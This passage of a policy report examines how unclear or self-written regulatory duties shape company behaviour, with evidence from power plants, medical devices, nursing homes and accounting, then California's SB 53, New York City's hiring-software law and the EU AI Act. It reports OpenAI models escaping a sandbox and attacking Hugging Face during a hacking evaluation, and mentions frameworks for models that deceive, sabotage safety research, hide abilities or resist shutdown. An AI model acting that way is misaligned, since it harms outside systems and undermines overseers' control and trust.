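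*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an early presentation of the research, reports that New York averaged 222 megawatts of new investment per year after its law passed, while Massachusetts averaged 7. Wind, land and market size could account for much of that gap, so comparing states by their record of reversals is more useful. Even so, past reversals are only a stand-in for what companies believed about the future, as Dorsey points out, and states that often reverse themselves may deter investors for other reasons.

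Holburn (2012) made a similar argument from two cases. Texas set a renewable capacity target in 1999, which led to a goal of 5,880 megawatts by 2015. The state had far exceeded that goal by 2010. In 2003, Ontario set a target of 2,700 megawatts by 2010, but it barely reached half of that. Holburn thinks higher regulatory risk in Ontario was one of several causes, though two cases can't show how much it contributed.

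These findings would count against some specific AI laws too, if companies doubt that the laws will last. For example, a developer may hesitate to build a reporting system around the RAISE Act's exact deadlines if they might not survive. Companies might invest more under an agency's open-ended duty than under a detailed statute that they expected a court or Congress to remove, if they trusted the agency not to change course after each election.

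### Medical devices before and after guidance

Research on medical devices examines the kind of uncertainty closest to what delegation creates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices, such as heart implants, before companies can sell them. When a company submits the first device of a new type, nobody has settled what evidence will be enough for approval.

*Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) compared companies that pioneered new high-risk medical devices with the companies that followed them. In the published version (2017), pioneers spent 34% longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. By a rough calculation, the delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, possibly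 because they were less able to afford the delay.

Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, by about 40% in the 2014 version of the paper. The guidelines therefore seem to have removed much of the delay caused by not knowing what the regulator wanted, without any new legislation.

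However, the FDA chooses when to publish. It may wait until its reviewers have seen enough devices to be comfortable with them, in which case approvals would have become faster anyway. The sample also leaves out devices that companies never submitted because the approval process looked too unclear, so the total effect on innovation could be larger than the delay suggests.

*How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* used as its test case the FDA's 2007 report on regulating nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to deliver drugs. It found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to practical applications, but only for emerging topics, where there was presumably the least precedent. An agency may well make companies more cautious if it announces that it will regulate something before it can explain how.

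The EU replaced its medical device laws with a stricter regulation that has applied since 2021. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* says that makers of first-of-a-kind software lack specific guidance, and cites a survey in which 81% of respondents found the law challenging. A 2026 review, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, acknowledges that until recently the argument that the regulation harms innovation rested largely on such reports.

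The review describes a new economic model that improves somewhat on earlier evidence. Patents run from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell a device under patent. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. But this result comes from a calibrated model, and it concerns delay rather than unclear rules. A slow review would use up just as much patent time if the rules were perfectly clear.

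### Why research spending often rises

*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) studied American companies in general and found that they invested less in buildings and equipment when policy uncertainty, measured with an index built from newspaper coverage, was high. The effect was stronger for companies whose investments are hard to reverse and for those that depend on government spending. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, investment rates fall by about 8.7% if uncertainty doubles, so a company that would have invested $100 million would invest about $91 million.

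The index covers taxes, public spending and other government policy, and it combines doubts about what rules will say, whether they will last and how they will be enforced. It also nearly tripled during the financial crisis, when companies had many other reasons to cut back. The finding on irreversible investment is more persuasive than the average effect because the theory specifically predicts it, although a recession might also hurt companies with such investments most.

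Elections for state governor give a cleaner test because their timing does not depend on the economy. *Political Uncertainty and Investment* found that investment fell by 5% before these elections, and by up to 15% among the companies most exposed to politics. *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty* (Atanassov, Julio and Leng, 2024) studied close elections and found that research and development increased, most strongly in high-tech and politically sensitive industries. A 2015 version of the study put the average increase in election years at 4.6%.

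Atanassov and colleagues explain the difference by treating research as a "growth option", a small payment now for the chance to make a larger investment later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cleaner industrial process costs $100 million to build and has an even chance of being worth $80 million or $120 million, depending on future rules. Research costing $15 million would let the company build the process once the rules are known. The company would build only in the good case, for a gain of $20 million, so the research is worth $10 million on average, and the company does not pay for it. If the rules are more uncertain and the process will be worth either $50 million or $150 million, the research is worth $25 million on average. The company now pays for the research, although the average value of the process has not changed.

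In *Waiting or Acting*, Wang found that polluting companies did more research on green technology when environmental regulation was uncertain, and that their toxic emissions fell. To test whether uncertainty was the cause, Wang used polarisation in US House of Representatives votes on environmental issues and the 2018 proposal of a new federal power plant rule.

Chinese evidence is less favourable. In *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, Wang, Wurgler and Zhang studied subsidy uncertainty using changes in the weather, which affect air pollution and therefore the subsidies that cities give. Companies in cities with less predictable subsidies spent less on green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer researchers. The two results need not conflict, because a company can gain from research that prepares it for several possible rules and still be unable to count on an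 uncertain subsidy to fund it.

*Constraining or Enabling Green Management and Technological Innovation* (Niu, Teirlinck and colleagues, 2025) found that, among companies listed in China between 2008 and 2022, uncertainty about climate policy encouraged new ways of managing environmental work but had a more limited effect on new green technology. New procedures are usually cheaper and easier to abandon than new machinery. They are also easier to show to an inspector, which might appeal to a company that does not yet know what the inspector will want.

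Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies may go ahead with even large investments when rules are unclear. They studied the power companies behind 80% of Germany's electricity generation while the rules of the EU's carbon market were still unsettled. The companies invested to secure resources that would help them compete, to make use of resources they already had, and to relieve pressure from governments and others around them.

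The German study contradicts Dorsey less than it seems to. It is a case study with no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same companies would have invested even more under settled rules. The two groups also faced different kinds of uncertainty. Florida's power companies might have escaped the new rule entirely, whereas German ones knew that carbon trading applied to them but were unsure about matters such as future permit allocations.

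| Study | What companies were unsure about | Kind of spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsey | Whether the rule would survive in their state | Scrubbers | Delayed until the court ruled |
| Fabrizio | Whether the state would keep its policy | Renewable power plants | Smaller increase |
| Stern | What evidence the regulator would accept | New medical devices | Slower approval for pioneers |
| Gulen and Ion | Government policy in general | Buildings and equipment | Fell |
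| Atanassov and colleagues | Who would govern | Research | Rose |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | How carbon trading would work | Power generation | Not necessarily delayed |

### Nursing homes with 31 requirements or more than a thousand

A UK government review found little research that directly compares broad and detailed rules, and noted that real systems usually mix the two. The most striking comparison is thirty years old and concerns nursing homes.

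After a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 broad requirements for nursing homes in 1987. Homes had to respect residents' dignity, for example, and provide a "homelike environment". By 1986, American homes had to meet more than 500 federal requirements, and state requirements often brought the total to over a thousand. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) asked whether two sets of inspectors would reach the same conclusion about the same home. They had expected the Australian system to do badly.

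In 50 Australian nursing homes, an experienced nurse and the official team rated each requirement at the same time, without conferring. They chose the same rating for "homelike environment" 88% of the time, and their overall scores for each home had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. American studies found much less agreement. When state and federal teams inspected 20 nursing homes in Wisconsin, they agreed on only 8% of the 437 faults they recorded between them. In Tennessee, a second team confirmed a quarter of the rules the first team had cited.

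The gap between the American and Australian figures is smaller than it appears. The Wisconsin inspections took place about a month apart on average, so conditions had time to change. In a later study where both American teams visited together, they agreed on 58% of the faults. The American figures count only faults, while the Australian ones also count agreement that a home had passed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that the Australian raters agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes.

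After watching 103 inspections in the two countries, they attributed the American results to overload, since nobody can check a thousand requirements in one visit. One inspector admitted to using about 10% of the state rules repeatedly and ignoring most of the rest. Another team found food problems so serious that it had no time to check them properly, so it recorded every dietary requirement as met and sent a dietician two weeks later. Inspectors often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, so the long list gave them more discretion than a short one would have.

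Detailed rules were also easier to game. Where inspectors counted how many residents took part in activities, a home could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. One saying among administrators was "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Australian homes could not prepare this way because their inspectors had no set procedure and relied heavily on talking to residents.

But it took training and discussion to give the broad words a shared meaning. About 93% of Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the requirements. Inspection teams discussed each requirement, then had to explain their ratings to the home's managers and hear their objections. The study therefore supports combining broad duties with training and regular argument. A legislature that supplied only the broad duties should not expect the same result. Braithwaite and Braithwaite also suspected serious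 inconsistencies between Australian states, which trained their inspectors separately.

The comparison is also limited because Australia's list was much shorter as well as vaguer, so 31 precise rules might have worked equally well. Two inspectors who agree can also both be wrong about whether residents are safe. Sheehy (2019) reports in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* that by 2019, after Australia had changed its rules, inspectors had found that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by the health company Bupa failed health and safety requirements.

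### Factories that wrote their own plans

During the 1990s, fourteen US states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution and to report their progress, but did not prescribe a target or a method. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Factories that had to plan made larger cuts in toxic releases and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report on the research grant, reports a difference of 30%.

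This is probably the best evidence from outside AI for laws like SB 53, because it measures what happened to the hazard itself. But the factories reported their own releases, and only had to report chemicals they used above a certain quantity. Stavins and Miller give the example of a factory that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of one, and its use of the other drops slightly, to below the reporting threshold. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, although the true total may be 995.

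They estimate that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from this effect. The threshold applied in every state, so it would distort Bennear's comparison only if the planning laws made factories more likely to drop below it. The laws may have done this, because a factory that stopped reporting a chemical could also show progress against its plan. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. AI developers that stay below a compute threshold also drop out of the records.

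Publishing information did little without the planning duty, at least in the one industry the researchers examined closely. Chlorine factories that had to disclose their toxic releases were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology. This is some reason to doubt that a transparency report will change what a developer does unless the law also requires the developer to plan.

In Stavins and Miller's model, planning laws work best when companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure and the regulator lacks information. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. The model also requires a strong link between a company's effort to manage a risk and how much the risk falls. A factory that traces where its solvent goes will often find waste, and cutting that waste saves money. But an AI developer might write an excellent plan for keeping a model under its control and still not know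 which safeguards work.

### Vague rules, honest people and accountants

In an experiment reported in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (2009), Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman compared the effects of doubt about a rule's meaning and doubt about its enforcement. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States read a story in which they could gain by breaking a rule. Some were unsure whether the conduct was illegal, while others knew it was but were unsure whether anyone would punish it. The students were less inclined to comply when the law itself was unclear.

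A simple calculation of expected fines would give the same result in both cases. The difference probably arises because an unclear law lets people do what suits them and still think of themselves as honest. But the students were answering questions about an imaginary situation, and they had no lawyers, colleagues or reputation to protect. Large companies have all of these, and some react to unclear rules with too much caution. Interviewees in *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, described a "caution first" culture at drug and device companies that delayed useful projects. They blamed both the complexity of existing rules and the lack of relevant ones.

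Accountants have long disagreed over whether to use detailed rules or broad principles. Under the old American rules, a company had to record a lease as a purchase if the payments came to at least 90% of the asset's value, so companies could set the payments at 89% and keep the debt off their books. In *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions* (2002), Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley collected 515 examples of attempts to make a company's profits look better from 253 auditors at one large firm. Managers tended to redesign the transaction when the rule was precise and to make favourable judgements when it was vague. Auditors were less likely to correct these two kinds of attempt than others.

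Vague wording may still produce more careful behaviour when somebody is likely to check. In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (2011), Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis asked experienced finance staff how they would record a lease. Those given the less precise text were less likely to choose the treatment that flattered the company, probably because they could not point to a number in the text if an auditor or regulator challenged them. Detailed rules do seem to offer legal protection. In *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* (2012), Dain Donelson, John McInnis and Richard Mergenthaler found that companies faced fewer shareholder lawsuits over accounts that fell under such rules.

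Accountants who follow vague principles answer to auditors, regulators and shareholders who know the field well and sue often, whereas the students in Feldman and Teichman's study answered to nobody. An open-ended AI duty could lead companies to behave like either group, depending on whether anyone outside the company can recognise a bad safety assessment.

### How far this carries over to AI developers

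The investment findings apply best to AI safety spending that, like spending on a scrubber, is hard to reverse, such as a laboratory useful for only one prescribed test. Much other safety spending is easier to reverse. Researchers can move to another project, and the chips that run a safety evaluation one week can train a model the next, so the developer has less to gain from waiting for clearer rules.

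The rise in research spending under uncertainty, which was strongest in high-tech industries, may not mean more safety research. Atanassov and colleagues count all research, and an AI developer that spends more on it may mostly be building more capable models. The growth option argument also assumes that the company will profit from what it learns. A company would profit from a better way to make chatbots reliable, but it might not profit from research on whether models deceive their evaluators unless a future law or customer required it.

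Short product cycles also make AI hard to compare with power plants. Florida's plants waited more than three and a half years for the court and burned different coal in the meantime. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release more than two dozen notable models in that time. A developer would be unlikely to stop selling AI until a rule became clear. It would keep releasing models with whatever safeguards it already had, so uncertainty would weaken protection on products in use, and a study of investment totals could miss that effect.

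The largest AI developers can afford to be pioneers in Stern's sense and could absorb an extra 7% in costs, but a seven-month delay would be harder to manage because it would leave a new model behind its competitors before anyone could buy it. No US law currently requires approval before release, so this problem would arise only if lawmakers added such a requirement. In that case, early guidance on what evidence the regulator would accept could be worth far more to developers than it was to device makers.

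The compliance findings are harder to apply to AI because they depend on observable results. An inspector can ask residents whether they like the food, and a state can add up pounds of toxic chemicals. There is no comparable measure of how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon. AI companies that write their own plans may therefore improve less than the factories Bennear studied, or they may improve just as much without anyone being able to tell.

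Australia had to train directors of nursing across the country before its broad requirements had a shared meaning. This should be easier in AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a regulator could meet each of them every month. But qualified regulators are scarce. The EU's model evaluation unit is small, and the Australian inspectors had the advantage of mostly judging work they had once done themselves.

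## What have AI developers done under open-ended duties?

Nobody has yet proved that a developer broke SB 53, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers are following it. Developers' safety frameworks range from short general statements to detailed procedures, and several leading companies loosened their commitments in 2025 and 2026. Under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which has a longer record, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and very few publish the information it requires.

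### A short framework and a detailed one

xAI's short framework, which Bullock considers enough to comply with SB 53, discloses much less than its competitors' frameworks typically do. Two documents that the companies published before the law took effect show how wide a range the text allows. One is xAI's framework of August 2025, and the other is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

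| Topic a framework must cover | xAI, August 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest in fewer than half the cases of an honesty test | Written descriptions of "high" and "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement |
| Safeguards | Refusals, instructions to the model, and filters | Separate safeguards against misuse and against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, with ways to judge whether they are sufficient |
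| Security of model weights | Enough to stop a motivated thief who is not working for a government | Security controls that a model needs once it reaches "high" |
| Internal governance | An intention to name an owner for each risk | An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders |

Each entry describes an "approach" to its topic, which is all SB 53 requires. xAI listed tests of biological and cyber knowledge as well as a limit on restricted queries, so an official who objected that the limit measures a model's behavior rather than its capabilities would still have to argue that xAI's approach is poor. The statute sets no standard of quality to support that argument.

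xAI's thresholds are actually the more exact of the two. Anyone with access to the model could rerun the honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, and see whether it was dishonest in 49% of cases or 51%. OpenAI's "high" level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help in making a known threat, so experts could disagree about the result. But a pass mark that tolerates dishonesty in 49 cases out of 100 offers little reassurance about losing control of a model. A regulator would find xAI's promise easy to enforce and would gain little safety by enforcing it.

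Even the detailed frameworks have received low independent scores. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Almost none stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or specified the point at which they would pause development.

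The most recent scoring is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year. According to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July 2026 report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its grades reflect its own view of what a good company would do. But readers can check whether a particular promise has disappeared by comparing the old and new documents. Neither scoring measures legal compliance, so a framework could do badly on both and still satisfy SB 53.

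*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's report on implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing California, but no state agency can enforce such a choice through regulations.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

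The framework calls for safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

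The two sides therefore disagreed about OpenAI's wording. SB 53's wording hardly mattered, because the statute clearly requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI broke its own rule on the facts the Midas Project alleges. If the model must also have long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI broke the rule depends on a test result.

That test result is also open to dispute. OpenAI told Fortune that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the company had measured autonomy well enough, and the framework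 lets OpenAI choose the method.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the text ambiguous. He criticized OpenAI for not changing its framework before the release. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework at any time if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI instead put its interpretation in the safety report for one model. If courts accepted that as sufficient, a developer could change what its framework requires without formally amending it.

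SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about compliance, but the legislature weakened this ban before passing the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption would probably cover OpenAI's claim that it complied, even if a court later rejected the company's reading of the framework. But the exemption applies only to statements, so it would not excuse a failure to install safeguards that the framework required.

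No public ruling has settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court itself.

### Do self-written duties bind?

On paper, a company can be held to wording that no legislator wrote, as the Midas Project's complaint shows. The complaint carried a possible fine, whereas a year earlier, in February 2025, it would only have been embarrassing.

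The company that wrote the sentence also has the best claim to know what it meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a California judge could apply the same idea to safety frameworks, which would give companies good reason to write clearly. But judges also tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, which would favour OpenAI. If the narrow reading prevailed, a vague framework would protect the company that wrote it by promising less and by making each promise harder to enforce.

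Evidence of a breach is also hard to obtain. The most likely source is an employee, and the California Legislature protected staff who report in good faith that a large developer has violated the law. Outside reviewers see only what the company allows. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave access to researchers from two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

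The July attack did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED reported that the law excludes events during such evaluations. An official of the Office of Emergency Services confirmed to legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

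The section of SB 53 that comes closest to covering unreleased models also gives developers discretion. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to the wording quoted on the web page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Legislators had earlier removed these assessments from the public disclosure duties and made the summaries confidential. The public therefore cannot know whether OpenAI warned of what happened in July in its summaries, or whether it treated its tests as internal use.

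California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced at the end of September that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. He sued the company in mid-November. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

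The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the first major enforcement action against a frontier developer. Its cover page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53, and does not cite SB 53. The unfair competition law can also reach conduct that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case. Attorney General Bonta has since joined a state senator in introducing a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

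### How the frameworks changed

Developers revised their frameworks repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and the revisions did not all go the same way.

| Revision | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion as a tracked risk, and allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Took theft by sophisticated insiders out of the security level it was about to apply to a new model | Looser |
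| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added thresholds for harmful manipulation, began to address models that might resist shutdown, and extended safety reviews to large internal deployments | Firmer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Gave up its pledge to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate, and promised regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap | Looser on pausing, firmer on disclosure |

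All three companies explained their changes publicly, although SB 53 was in force only for the last revision. OpenAI said that if it used its clause on rivals, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. If such a clause is part of a framework that is binding under SB 53, a company that uses it to lower its safeguards is still following its framework, so the reduction is lawful.

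Anthropic's 2026 change shows another limit of the law. In December 2025 the company announced a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, as its framework for SB 53 and similar laws. It kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. The pledge to pause was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could probably have dropped it without giving reasons under SB 53, unless the compliance document contained the same pledge.

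The company gave reasons anyway, arguing that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on, and that the hardest safeguards needed cooperation across the industry. SB 53 would treat this argument the same way whether it is persuasive or merely convenient, because the law requires a public justification without setting a standard for its quality.

Splitting the documents is sensible legal practice because it lets a company announce ambitious goals without being fined for missing them. Without the split, some companies might announce fewer goals. But with it, the law may bind companies only to the promises their lawyers are willing to have enforced. There is no direct evidence that this has weakened any framework. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened commitments in the spring of 2025, before SB 53 existed, and competition is the more obvious explanation for those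 changes.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is older than the frontier AI laws and much more specific about what a covered company must do. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and reports an "impact ratio" like the 0.8 for the recruitment software in the Article 9 example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a low one and keep using the tool.

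The uncertainty is about who the law covers. It applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's regulation, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override conclusions that people have reached. If a recruiter sees a score beside each CV, the employer needs an audit if the score counts for more than anything else, but not if it has the same weight as work experience. Only the employer knows how much weight the score gets, and the law does not require it to record or publish its conclusion about whether the law applies.

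City officials began enforcement in July 2023. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might not use the kind of software it covers, or might have decided that its software falls outside the definition. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so the figures do not establish how many employers broke the law.

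Employers had a reason to reach the convenient conclusion, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. *Auditing Work*, another 2024 study, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. It concluded that the unclear definitions had let auditors, software vendors and employers decide what the law meant in practice, in ways that failed to protect applicants.

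The New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline with complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right office.

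The size of the fines does not explain this record, because each day of use counts as a separate violation. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 260 working days could owe about $389,000. But for two years, employers had little reason to expect anyone to check. The New York evidence therefore suggests that weak enforcement combined with employers' freedom to decide whether the law covered them led to this record, but it cannot separate the two effects.

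OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex. Based on tests it had chosen, the company judged that the model lacked the ability that would have triggered the duty. The Midas Project could challenge this judgement because OpenAI published it, whereas New York City's employers are not required to publish theirs.

### Engineers and the EU AI Act

Researchers have also studied people preparing for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. The studies are small and mostly German, and they took place before those duties applied to anyone.

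*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports a study inside a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Simon Jarvers was both a researcher and the start-up's AI governance officer, which gave the study unusual access but made independence harder. He condensed the Act's text into 14 requirements, with help from legal scholars where the wording was unclear, and the team then discussed how to meet them.

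The engineers welcomed requirements that also improved the product, and considered some others already met by their existing work. They tended to see duties aimed at verification, such as producing documents for an outside checker, as box-ticking. Their reactions depended heavily on whether they could see who benefited from a requirement. Clearer legal wording alone might not have changed this, since they would still have had to produce the documents. The company's products were not in the high-risk category, but its managers had decided to prepare in case later ones were.

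Other studies found gaps between the law and daily work. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (*From Obligation to Specification*, 2026) interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners. The respondents considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no structured way to turn its duties into project requirements or to pass on changes in the rules. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) examines teams that release software every two or three weeks. The Act requires a risk management system, but each team must work out where the list of risks belongs and who keeps it up to date. The researchers wrote a 12-item guideline and tested it with a survey and 11 interviews. Practitioners found it understandable and relevant, but its feasibility varied by organisation. The paper also cites earlier research in three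 German organisations, where staff kept up their pace by bypassing company policies that regulation had prompted.

Companies without lawyers can use free online tools meant to show them what the Act requires. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. They wrote six test cases, among them software that screens CVs, an email spam filter and a banned system for reading employees' emotions. They entered each case into the eight questionnaire-based tools, which produced 48 reports.

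The reports usually gave a risk category and a list of duties, but often failed to establish whether the tool's user had made the AI system or only used it, although makers and users have different duties. Many recommendations repeated the legal text without naming a task or a person to do it. The tools covered risk classification fairly consistently, but covered data governance, robustness and cybersecurity less well. Tao and colleagues warn that such reports could give companies a false sense of compliance. They did not observe any company acting on a bad report, so this harm remains a prediction, but one of the tools received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

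### Can companies learn from an unclear duty?

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* that nobody can remove all legal uncertainty from AI rules in advance, and that a reasonable amount of it helps regulators and companies to learn. They use the sociologist James Coleman's "bathtub" diagram, which connects society's rules with individuals' behaviour. One side shows how the law forces companies to work out what an abstract duty means in practice. The other shows how companies, auditors and standards bodies compare their solutions, and how the European Commission uses this evidence to adjust the rules. They see legal certainty as the long-term aim, but argue that officials cut this process short if they fix the details too early.

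Deckenbrunnen and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure whether learning happened. Their argument depends on evidence reaching the people who can change the rules. The EU AI Act provides for this with incident reports and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under official supervision. California's first year was less encouraging because state officials had no right to a report on the July attack, which was probably the year's most instructive incident. Legislators learned from it only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish information about it. New York City's employers interpreted an unclear law for more than two years, but the city learned very little from their interpretations because they did not have to disclose them.

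### Minimal compliance, overcompliance, delay and safety gains

| Response | Best example | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal compliance | xAI's framework under SB 53 | Published text, and Bullock's legal judgement |
| Minimal compliance or avoidance | New York City employers | A count of 391 employers and an official audit, but unclear how many the law covered |
| Overcompliance | The start-up that prepared for duties that did not apply to its products | One company, studied by its own employee |
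| Delay | Meta's decision not to release an advanced model in the EU | The company's own explanation, which Tao and colleagues report |
| Safety gains | Stronger safeguards that Anthropic switched on for a new model in May 2025, as its policy required | The company's published account, from before SB 53 |

The evidence is strongest for minimal compliance, partly because it is the easiest response to see. Anyone can count pages or missing audits, but companies that do too much for fear of the law rarely announce it. Meta's explanation deserves caution, since a company that dislikes a law benefits from blaming it. The start-up's early preparation might equally have been good planning, because its future products could fall into the high-risk category.

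The best evidence that self-written rules can improve safety comes from Anthropic. When the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, it released the model with stronger security and tighter filters, as its own policy required. But the policy was voluntary at the time, and Anthropic had loosened the relevant security requirement eight days earlier. There is no comparable public example of a developer adding a safeguard because SB 53 made its framework binding.

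No study isolates the effect of delegation on any of these responses. SB 53 applied to every large developer on the same day, so there is no similar group of companies outside the law to compare them with. Competition, new abilities and the summer's incidents also changed developers' behaviour at the same time. New York may soon provide a rough test. From January 2027 it will require developers to describe their practices "in detail", while the California duty stays the same. If the companies with the shortest frameworks rewrite them that winter, the stricter wording will be a plausible cause, but New York's new office and its power to make regulations could also explain the change.

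## What happens when officials use broad older powers over AI?

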